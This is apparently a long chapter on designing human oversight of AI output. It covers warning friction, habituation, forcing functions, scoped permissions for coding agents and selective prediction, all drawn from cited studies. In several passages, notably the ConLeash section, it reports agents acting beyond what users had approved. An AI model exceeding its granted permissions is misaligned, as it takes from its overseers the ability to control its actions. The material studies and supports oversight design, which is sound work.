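A confidence cue helps only people who take it in. Friction is a deliberate delay, question or extra step before someone can accept an output, and it is meant to make people look longer. In the speed-accuracy model, a few extra seconds can triple the share of errors a person catches, but only if the screen shows some evidence. Friction could therefore help the programmer, but it would help the man at the stove only if it made him go to the chat.

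### Changing how a warning looks

The mildest kind of friction is to change how a warning looks each time it appears. This adds no step but makes the warning harder to dismiss by habit. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned the brains of people looking at security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling with repeated viewing, but it fell much less when the warning's appearance changed.

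Some of the same researchers then tried varying the look of warnings on people's own phones. For three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked apps from an online store, which the researchers secretly ran. The researchers told them to reject any app that asked for one of four risky permissions, such as deleting their photos. One group always saw the same warning design, while the other saw 16 designs in rotation. Both groups rejected 87% of the risky apps at the start. By the end, the first group rejected 55% and the second 76%.

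Nothing bad happened to students in either group when they accepted a risky app, so both had the same chance to learn that the warnings didn't matter. The 21-point difference must therefore come from the design of the warnings. This result is better evidence of habituation than the hospital records could give. The students also became habituated while seeing only about five warnings per weekday, whereas the programmer gets 14 prompts in an afternoon.

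Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. *The Fog of Warnings* reports an online experiment in which people who had become used to a frequent, harmless notification paid less attention to a security warning they had never seen. The effect was stronger when the two looked alike. If a phone uses the same box for software updates and for an AI agent's requests, people are therefore probably learning to ignore the requests.

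### Delaying the button

A stronger method is to disable the "allow" button for a few seconds and draw attention to the most important information. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, tested this on 2,277 people who thought they were reviewing online games. One game's site asked them to install software, in a dialog that named the publisher as either "Microsoft" or "Miicr0s0ft".

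| Dialog | Installed the genuine software | Installed the fake | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63% | 61% | 0.06 |
| Publisher's name in yellow on black | 65% | 39% | 0.64 |
| Name highlighted, button disabled for five seconds | 60% | 31% | 0.73 |
| Name revealed gradually over four seconds | 56% | 30% | 0.67 |
| Name must be retyped | 60% | 32% | 0.70 |

The d′ values follow from the installation rates, with a refusal of the fake counted as a hit. With the ordinary dialog, people could hardly tell fake software from genuine software. The other four dialogs made them much better at telling the two apart and only slightly more reluctant to install genuine software.

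A longer delay didn't add much. In a second experiment, a game asked for access either to a harmless cookie or to every file on the computer. When the researchers lengthened the delay from five seconds to ten, the share of people who granted access to all their files fell from 27% to 19%. But the share who accepted the cookie also fell, from 36% to 24%, so people seem to have become less patient rather than more discerning. Each group had fewer than 40 people.

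Many AI coding tools already have a kind of delay because they show code a little at a time as the model writes it. In *From Tokens to Structure*, Su, Brasser and colleagues (2026) slowed the display to reading speed and tracked programmers' eye movements. Each of 53 people saw one short program all at once, one that appeared character by character, and one that appeared in meaningful pieces, with the outline of a loop before its contents. The researchers had usable eye data for 44 of them.

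When code appeared gradually, people looked at fewer places, stayed longer at each, and jumped back to earlier lines less often. Seven people stopped early when they saw the whole program at once, and nobody did when it appeared gradually. People looked longer at code that appeared in meaningful pieces than at code that appeared one character at a time, but their quiz scores were nearly the same.

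The quizzes were too easy to separate the groups well, and nobody had to find a mistake. A longer gaze may mean deeper thought, or just that there was nothing else on the screen yet. People can also defeat this kind of delay by looking away. In interviews, 60% of the participants said they normally wait until an AI tool has finished before they read its code, and one usually switched to another tab or a paper in the meantime.

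### Asking for an answer first

People can daydream during a delay. Cognitive forcing functions are designs that push them to think, for example by making them answer a question before they see the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three such designs in an experiment where people looked at a photo of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI suggested answers and was right 75% of the time.

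Some people saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the suggestion. These three forcing designs did about equally well, so the researchers pooled their results. The figures below are for picking the right ingredient to remove.

| | AI shown immediately | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
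| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Right overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

When people were forced to think, their success rate on questions the AI got wrong more than tripled, rising 19 points, but their overall score barely changed. The AI was right on three-quarters of the questions, and the averages imply that people's success on those fell from about 72% to 67%. This smaller loss applied to three times as many questions, so it nearly cancelled out the gain.

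If those effects held at other error rates, forcing would improve overall accuracy only when the AI was wrong more than about one time in five. At the 2% error rate of the invented example, it would do more harm than good unless missed errors were much worse than needless rejections. The five-point loss could be due to chance, so the one-in-five figure is rough.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex than the plain one (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). Trust and preference were slightly lower too, but not by enough to rule out chance. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy thinking hard, as measured by a short questionnaire, gained more on the complete answer. Their success rose from 2% to 11%, while other people's rose from 3% to 6%. The two groups gained about equally on picking the ingredient, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%. The researchers' conclusion that the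 benefits went mostly to people who enjoy thinking hard therefore holds only for the complete answer.

A 30-second wait is also hopeless for brief messages. At 200 notifications a day, it would take up an hour and 40 minutes.

What the question asks also matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before judging the draft, some had to identify assumptions behind the plan, some had to say what would happen if one of its steps changed, and some had to do both. The question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without making the task feel harder. Asking both questions was no better and possibly worse. People thought the "what if" question was more helpful, so choosing between the two by user preference would have meant picking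 the less effective one.

### Making people retype it

Some software requires people to type a name before it deletes something. In the experiment with fake software, retyping the publisher's name slowed people down more than any other design. Of people who had to retype the name, 8% installed the fake and then failed to pick out the publisher's name from a list, compared with 51% of those who saw the ordinary dialog.

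But 31 of the 96 people in the retyping group still installed it. Eight of them couldn't identify the name they had just typed, but the other 23 could. Retyping got some people to notice the misspelling, but they went ahead anyway, and they often said that they trusted their antivirus software to protect them.

Retyping has its main advantage after people have seen the same dialog many times. In a third experiment, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues had people answer the same dialog as often as they could for five minutes. One field showed only how many dialogs they had dismissed, until it told them to click "No" instead of "Yes". With an ordinary dialog, 14% obeyed the first time. Yellow-on-black text, which had worked well when people saw it once, now did no better (15%). A delay with highlighting raised the figure to 59%, and retyping raised it to 73%.

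The same team then varied how many repetitions people went through first. *Harder to Ignore?* reports that, with no friction, the share of people who responded to the change fell to a third when there was more repetition. More repetition also weakened some of the designs that used friction. The two that held up forced people to do something with the changed field. For the programmer, the equivalent would be typing the name of the folder she is about to delete. Clicking "I have read this" wouldn't count, because she can do that without looking at the folder.

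### The hospital trial that worked too well

A hard stop blocks an action. In 2006, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested something close to a hard stop on orders that combined warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both drugs are much more likely to bleed. Hospital policy already required a pharmacist to phone any clinician who ordered both, but some clinicians prescribed them together anyway.

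In *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe how they and their colleagues randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians, mostly junior doctors, to the usual phone call or to a new alert. The alert cancelled the order and displayed a message that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need". To get past it, clinicians had to phone the pharmacy or state that the antibiotic was meant to prevent one particular kind of pneumonia. They used the pneumonia exception only seven times.

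The researchers counted an order as a success if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes. In the new group, 57% of the 194 alerts led to a success. In the other group, the software silently recorded 148 orders that would have triggered the alert, and 13.5% of them were successes. The new alert worked best in its first three months and then steadily became less effective, though it still did better than the comparison at the end. Even a block may become less effective as people get used to it, much as drivers learned to satisfy their cars' reminders.

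The trial was due to last seven months, but the hospital's ethics board stopped it after six. Four patients in the new group had gone without a drug they needed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, never got it as a preventive treatment. The other two waited one day and three days for warfarin. None of them was harmed, according to Penn Medicine, the university's health system. The board had at first questioned the trial because it was so sure the alert would work that it thought it unethical to leave half the clinicians without it.

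If the alert hadn't changed anything, clinicians would have dropped about 26 of those 194 orders. They dropped 111, so the alert stopped roughly 85 orders, or about 21 for each patient whose treatment it delayed. Many of the 85 might have done no harm, and some might have been the right treatment, since a dropped order shows only that the clinician followed the alert. The researchers didn't count how many patients bled, and they said it was unclear whether the benefits outweighed the risks. Because they were looking for delays caused by the alert, the trial also doesn't show how often patients in the other group waited too long.

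Strom said in HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good?* that hard alerts "should be used extremely judiciously". He gave the example of a doctor who prescribes isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, to a pregnant woman. A block makes sense there because the doctor would almost never be right to go ahead, whereas doctors were sometimes right to prescribe warfarin and the antibiotic together.

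### Saving friction for where it pays

The earlier rule for when to check an output also works for friction. A delay or question is worth adding when

p × g × L > t

where p and L are the chance and cost of an error, as before, g is how much the friction raises the chance of catching it and t is the time the friction takes. Suppose g is 30 percentage points:

| | Chance it's wrong | Cost of missing it | Average time saved by friction |
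|---|---|---|---|
| Command that could destroy the project | 1 in 200 | 8 hours | 43 s |
| The same command, with a backup | 1 in 200 | 10 minutes | 0.9 s |
| Family-chat summary | 1 in 50 | 5 minutes | 1.8 s |

A five-second delay is worthwhile only in the first case. The second row shows how much depends on whether someone can undo the action. A company that keeps good backups can run most commands without added friction, and the backups also protect people who would have missed the error even with that friction.

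Friction also gets less useful the more often people see it. If repetition cut g to a third, as it cut people's responses to ordinary dialogs, the 43 seconds would shrink to about 14 seconds. Putting the delay on all 14 of the programmer's prompts could therefore weaken it on the one where she needs it.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest adding friction only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. The choice of cases would depend on the person and on how uncertain the AI is. Collins and colleagues (2024) tested selective friction with a language model. On some topics, people had to click past a reminder of how their own knowledge compared with the model's before seeing its answer. They asked for fewer answers on those topics, and their accuracy hardly changed. But the reminder also changed how often they asked on topics where it didn't appear.

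### Approving an area instead of an action

The other way to save attention is to ask less often. Most agents let people click "always allow", but this usually covers far more than the person had in mind. Someone who clicks it to let an agent search a folder of sales documents may have allowed it to search the whole computer, because the permission applies to the search tool, not the folder.

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConLeash, a program that offers users narrower choices. For example, when an agent wants to search for a price list, the user can allow searches in that file only or anywhere in the sales folder. ConLeash then lets similar requests through and asks again when the agent goes outside the approved area, sends data somewhere new, touches more sensitive data or does something different, such as deleting instead of reading.

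Sixteen people tried both ConLeash and ordinary prompts. Only three said they normally read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "always allow" just to make prompts go away. They gave a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with ordinary prompts. ConLeash could then let 41.9% of the agent's actions through without asking, and 15 of the 16 people preferred it.

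The researchers also replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers. In 291 of 1,435 actions, the agent went beyond what the user had already approved. ConLeash flagged 278 of these. Ordinary "always allow" permissions flagged none, and Anthropic's automated check stopped six, though it is designed to catch dangerous actions rather than unapproved ones. Most of the 291 were probably harmless, but they made up a fifth of all actions, so even a perfect version of ConLeash would have interrupted these developers often.

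People could also give ConLeash fixed rules in their own words, such as never sending a tax form to anyone. It enforced 45 of 48 correctly and failed on vague ones like "don't touch my photos". In Yan's study, people who set standing rules still approved most of the overreach they were asked about. ConLeash blocks any action that breaks a fixed rule and doesn't ask, so users have no chance to approve it.

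### Approving a plan, or waiting for a batch

An agent can also ask once for approval of its whole plan, and Claude Code users reject 39% of these plans. Users see the plan before the work starts, when it is easy to change. But they can't tell from a plan to "delete the old files" that the agent will later choose the wrong folder. Plan approval therefore works best with a limit on where the agent can act, so that it has to ask again to go further than the plan suggested.

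The equivalent for notifications is batching, which means holding them back and delivering them together. In an experiment with 237 people (Fitz et al., 2019), those who got their notifications in three batches a day felt more attentive and productive, and in a better mood, than those who got them as usual. People who got none felt more anxious and worried about missing something.

The experiment measured how people felt, not whether they caught errors. Batching should let the man at the stove read at a better time, after dinner instead of during it. But at 200 notifications a day, each batch would hold about 67, and people facing a pile of messages want a summary and are least inclined to check it. The Register (2016), reporting on research into when to show security messages, pointed out that scammers could use good timing too, by waiting for a quiet moment to show their fake pop-ups.

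### Whether fewer prompts mean fewer catches

The obvious objection is that a person can't stop an action they never see. Asking less often therefore has to make people better at the prompts that remain. If s is the share of harmful actions that still trigger a prompt, asking less often catches more of them only when

s × new catch rate > old catch rate

How large s must be depends on how much people improve. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands overall and about 17% early in their sessions. If seeing fewer prompts only kept people at that early rate, s would have to be at least 80%. If it tripled the catch rate, which would reverse the drop that Bravo-Lillo and colleagues measured, s would have to be at least a third.

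Yan's study supports the objection. When an AI model removed eight harmless prompts out of 18, people blocked slightly less of the overreach than those who saw every prompt. But 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone. In the app store experiment, students' responses to warnings partly recovered after a day or more without any, which suggests that a rest helps people who have seen many.

People also don't tolerate constant prompts. Many Claude Code users turn permission checks off, and for them even a few well-chosen prompts would be better than none.

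ConLeash flagged 95.5% of the actions that went outside what people had approved, well above the 80% needed in the harder case. It might flag a much smaller share of harmful actions, because an agent can do a lot of damage inside an approved folder. An automated check could catch some of those harmful actions.

A scoped approval would have exposed the programmer's mistake. If she had allowed deletions only inside the folder of old files, most of the first 13 commands might have run without a prompt. The fourteenth names the folder above it, so the agent would have had to stop and ask. She might then have seen one prompt that afternoon instead of 14, and it would have appeared because the command reached outside the approved folder. If she also had to type the folder's name to confirm, she would have had to read the one word that was wrong.

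## Going back to the original source

The man at the stove could catch the error in his summary if he saw the aunt's message. A designer could link the summary to that message, or show the aunt's own words beside the summary or in place of it. The phone could also show him the message instead of the summary only when the AI is unsure. A link takes the most effort, because he has to tap it to see the message.

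### How often people follow links

The best data on this come from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of many search pages. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed a month of browsing by 900 American adults. On pages with a summary, they clicked a source in it on 1% of visits and an ordinary search result on 8%. On pages without a summary, they clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits. The typical summary had 67 words, which take about 17 seconds to read. Many people apparently wanted nothing more. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

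The true figure may be a little above 1%, because Pew counted only the first three sources in each summary. It also had to run the searches again in April to find out which ones produced summaries. Longer searches and questions are more likely to produce summaries, which could explain part of the difference in clicks. But the difference remained when the same team adjusted for the wording of the search and each person's habits (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*). The paper also notes that a phone may show no sources until the reader taps "Show more."

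An experiment confirmed that the summaries themselves reduce clicks. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) used a browser extension to hide AI Overviews from 374 people for two weeks, while 396 others searched as usual. On searches that triggered an Overview, people who saw it clicked through to outside sites 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 times for people who didn't. In a later article, they reported that links inside the Overviews received about 8% of all clicks. If that share applies to searches with an Overview, people clicked those links about three times per hundred searches.

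People seldom leave chatbots for a source either. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, followed American households on desktop computers and found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to an outside site, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. Some of the ChatGPT sessions offered no source to open, because ChatGPT had answered without searching the web. But people skip most links even when they have a clear reason to open them. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, but hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked about 12%.

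Clicks are an imperfect measure of how often people check an answer. People may click because they want to buy the product, or not click because they already know the answer, and many searches matter too little to be worth checking. Still, if people open the sources on 1% of visits, those links can add at most one percentage point to the catch rate.

Links that nobody opens can do harm if they make an answer look reliable. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared six models and found no clear relationship between how often they cited sources and how often they were right. GPT-5 cited sources in 98% of its answers and got 85% right, while Gemini 3 Pro cited them in 85% and got 94% right. Six models are too few to rule out a relationship, but a reader has no good reason to treat a link alone as evidence that an answer is right.

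### What people say about checking

People describe themselves as more careful than the click data suggest. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they check AI output at least sometimes, and 13% said they always do. Only 25% mentioned comparing it with other sources.

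These answers don't necessarily contradict the click data. Someone who checks one answer in fifty can truthfully say they sometimes check. Many respondents said they check by running a new search, which Pew would have counted as more searching, not as a click on a source. Some probably also exaggerated.

About 11% said they check when an answer looks suspicious or conflicts with what they know. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it misses errors that raise no suspicion. Others had stopped checking because the AI had usually been right, like the drivers who came to trust their cars. One respondent said, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step."

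The survey also asked people to mark the parts of sample notices that they liked or found helpful. They preferred instructions such as "Double-check for accuracy!" to statements that AI can make mistakes, which most of them already knew. Kelley and colleagues recommend telling people how to check instead of repeating the warning. They didn't test whether such instructions change what people do.

### Asking people to read before they share

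A well-timed reminder can get more people to open a source. In June 2020 Twitter began showing a prompt to some users who were about to retweet an article they hadn't opened, asking whether they wanted to open it first (Wagner, 2020, *Read before you RT*). They could still retweet it without reading.

That September, according to the technology news site TNW, Twitter said that people opened articles 40% more often after seeing the prompt. The number of people who opened an article before retweeting it rose by 33%, and some decided not to share it after all.

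Twitter gave only relative increases. If 10% of people had opened the article before sharing it, a 33% rise would bring that to about 13%, and most people would still share it without opening it. The company also didn't say whether people shared fewer false stories. *Are you sure you want to share that?* points out that Twitter could see only clicks made on Twitter, so it also prompted people who had read the article elsewhere.

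The prompt had the advantage of appearing just before an action that affects other people. The man at the stove only reads his summary, so there is no obvious moment to interrupt him. But if he started to forward it to his sister, the phone could offer to open the aunt's message first. He would see that prompt far less often than he sees summaries, so he would get used to it more slowly.

### Showing the source's own words

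Quoting the source lets people see some of the evidence without a tap. "The doctors might let her go home by Sunday" takes 2.3 seconds to read, compared with 1.5 seconds for the AI's summary, but it shows him the word "might", which the summary leaves out. Showing publishers' own headlines would also have prevented Apple's false news alerts.

Copying the words prevents the AI from paraphrasing them wrongly, but it can still choose the wrong words to copy. "Go home by Sunday" is also an exact quotation from the aunt, and it is as misleading as the summary. The AI might quote her accurately but miss her later message that the doctors had changed their minds, or it might quote a cousin who had misunderstood her. Glassman's figures for twins were likewise correct but out of context.

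A language model asked to quote a document may make up the quotation. In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave 26 film-makers, journalists and other storytellers an AI assistant that answered with quotations from documents about climate stories. In one version, ordinary software compared each quotation with the document and underlined the quotation in green, yellow or red, depending on how closely the words matched. Clicking on the quotation opened the document at the right place.

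The software marked 84 of 1,340 quotations yellow or red. The researchers checked these and found that the model had invented 37, attributed 36 to the wrong source and paraphrased six. The other five were false alarms. So 94% of the warnings were right, compared with 39% for the confidence cue in the earlier example. Software can compare two strings of words much more reliably than a model can judge whether its own claim is true.

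But a green underline means only that the words are in the document. One participant called some answers about hydrogen misleading, and another complained of outdated sources. A text comparison can't detect either problem. The researchers didn't review the green quotations, so the number of misleading ones is unknown.

People hovered over citations an average of 21 times with the underlines and 3.5 times without them. Nearly all the extra hovering was on the underlines themselves, which the plain version didn't have, so the sixfold increase exaggerates how much more checking people did. The number of people who opened at least one source is a better measure. Of the 26 people, 17 did so with the underlines and 11 without. The average number of sources opened rose from 1.8 to 2.6, which could be chance. People also trusted the underlined version more. The experiment didn't measure whether they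 caught more bad quotations.

### Passages or explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, measured how accurately people judged answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs that shared the most significant words with the answer, and a third read an AI's explanation of why the answer was right.

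People who had the three paragraphs judged the answers faster than those who had the whole article, and about as accurately. Those who read an explanation were also fast, but they trusted the AI more and caught fewer errors. For complicated answers, such as an article's main finding, the whole article may still be best.

The researchers had told the model to justify each answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes pointed out the error instead. A model asked to look for faults might have helped people more. But many products probably have the same weakness, since an AI's explanation is also AI output that needs checking. A paragraph quoted from the article can be irrelevant, but it won't contain invented support for a wrong answer. If the answer names Alberta and the study took place in Scotland, no unaltered extract will place the study in Alberta.

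### Reviewing an agent's work

An agent that uses the web leaves a trace, a record of its steps with screenshots of the pages it visited. The trace contains much of the original evidence, but it is long. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies at Microsoft of how well people find errors in such traces. Each study had 12 participants.

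In the first study, people used an agent to work out, among other things, how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six cases the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and guessed it. Only three people noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. Another participant read in the trace that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, although the order contained only two.

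The second study tested three shorter displays. People caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But people's comments suggest why the flowchart did worst. They often accepted a wrong answer because the steps looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows the steps without revealing errors such as a misread price.

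For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to highlighted passages in the full trace and compared this new display with the original one. The published averages imply the counts in the first two rows:

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s |
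| Average confidence when they missed one (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, which the researchers don't consider a meaningful gain. All of that rise came from two fewer false alarms. People found errors faster but didn't find more of them, and they were more confident when they were wrong. With so few people, the study could have missed a moderate improvement in accuracy.

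The checklist may have caused some of the false confidence. The researchers wrote it by hand but based it on the agent's account, so a requirement the agent wrongly reported meeting got a green tick. Participants could also use a browser, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden differences between the displays. Few people would do that for an ordinary request, let alone during a glance.

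This suggests that the prompt should show the programmer what her command would do, not the agent's description of it. Before a deletion, ordinary software could list the files the command would delete. If the list included code she had written that morning, she could see that without working out the folder's path. A list of 4,000 files would be too long to read, but the total would be a warning if she expected to delete 30.

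### When to withhold the AI's version

In selective prediction, an AI gives its answer when it is confident enough and otherwise leaves the decision to a person. The classic rule for choosing between the two comes from the engineer C. K. Chow. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for withholding an answer, the AI should answer only when its chance of being right is above 1 − c. With c = 0.2, for example, that chance must be above 80%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) dates the rule to 1970.

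Chow's rule assumes that nobody checks the answers. To include a reader who catches some errors, let

- p be the chance that the AI's version is right
- c_s be the cost of reading the original
- c_e be the cost of an error that nobody catches
- d be the chance that the reader catches an error

Suppose that a caught error costs nothing. Showing the AI's version then does harm only when it is wrong and the reader misses the mistake, so its average cost is (1 − p)(1 − d)c_e. Withholding it costs c_s, because the reader has to read the original. Showing the AI's version is cheaper when

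(1 − p)(1 − d)c_e < c_s

which is the same as

p > 1 − c_s / (c_e(1 − d))

If an uncaught error costs 20 times as much as reading the original, the thresholds are:

| Chance that the reader catches an error (d) | Show the AI's version only if p is above |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.95 |
| 15% | 0.94 |
| 60% | 0.88 |
| 80% | 0.75 |

An AI should withhold more when people are worse at checking its output. If readers catch 15% of errors, slightly more than Anthropic's testers did, the threshold for showing output is less than one percentage point lower than if they catch none. A designer who expects people to check at a glance should therefore set the threshold almost as if nobody were checking.

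The formula makes careful readers look slightly better than they are, because it leaves out the time they spend checking. If catching 80% of errors takes half as long as reading the original, the threshold for those readers is about 0.88 instead of 0.75.

The time lost by opening the chat or trusting a wrong summary also varies from one message to another, and the version of the rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows for this. The man at the stove needs ten seconds to open the chat and loses five minutes to a wrong summary. If he can't catch any errors from the summary alone, the threshold is about 0.967. Since 98% of his summaries are right, the phone should normally show them. But if a wrong summary would send him on a pointless hour's drive to his grandmother's house, the threshold is 0.997, and the phone should show him the aunt's message even when the AI is 99%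 sure.

### What withholding needs from the AI

Chow's rule is the best possible rule only if the AI knows the exact probability that it is right, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls that knowledge impossible in practice. But the AI doesn't always need the exact figure, only whether it is above or below the threshold. If the threshold is 94%, it makes no difference whether a summary is 96% or 99% likely to be right.

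Real models do this imperfectly. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs with 50 errors, a good cue flagged 30 of the errors and a more typical one flagged 15, and both also flagged about 48 correct outputs. Suppose the phone shows the original for every flagged output. The table gives the total cost, counting one reading of an original as 1 and an uncaught error as 20:

| | Reader catches 15% of errors | Reader catches 80% of errors |
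|---|---|---|
| Always show the AI's version | 850 | 200 |
| Withhold what the good cue flags | 418 | 158 |
| Withhold what the typical cue flags | 658 | 203 |
| Always show the original | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Withholding outputs most helps people who barely check them. Even the typical cue reduces the poor checker's loss by nearly a quarter. It very slightly increases the good checker's loss, because most of the outputs it withholds were correct and the good checker would have caught most of the wrong ones anyway.

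### How people react when the AI holds back

These calculations assume that people handle a case the AI passes to them as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption on 259 clinicians. The clinicians read the records of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each of three possible causes. They first worked without AI. Then one group saw all of an AI's predictions, while the other saw only the correct ones, because the AI withheld its wrong predictions and displayed a message that it "defers to you".

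On the decisions where the AI was unreliable, clinicians were right 62% of the time on their own and 50% when they saw its predictions. Withholding those predictions restored only part of the lost accuracy. Clinicians also failed more often than when they worked alone to treat conditions that needed treatment, especially if they had never used AI in their practice.

It isn't clear why. Each clinician in that group had ticked a box confirming that the AI might or might not believe the patient had the condition. Some may still have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. A real system would probably do worse, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to make sure the AI withheld every wrong prediction.

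The wording of the message matters too. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) found, using wildlife conservation data, that people's accuracy depended on whether they knew the AI's prediction and whether they knew that the AI had deferred to them. If the phone displayed "No summary available", the man at the stove might think the family chat contained nothing important. Showing the aunt's message avoids this problem by giving him something to read.

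### The time it takes

Reading the original takes up the time that the summary was meant to save. If someone gets 200 notifications a day and spends ten seconds on the original of each, that takes 33 minutes. Withholding only the summaries that the good cue flags, about 8% of them, would reduce this to about two and a half minutes. That is not long, but many of the interruptions would come at bad moments, such as when the person is cooking or in a meeting.

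Summaries may also save people less time and effort than designers expect. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people without AI Overviews were as satisfied with Google as people who had them, said they found information just as easily, and ran about as many searches. More than 95% noticed no change or weren't sure. These are people's own impressions over two weeks, and the published results don't show how much time the Overviews saved. A search page without a summary also still shows short extracts from its sources, while a phone that shows eleven messages instead of a one-line summary gives the man at the stove much more to read.
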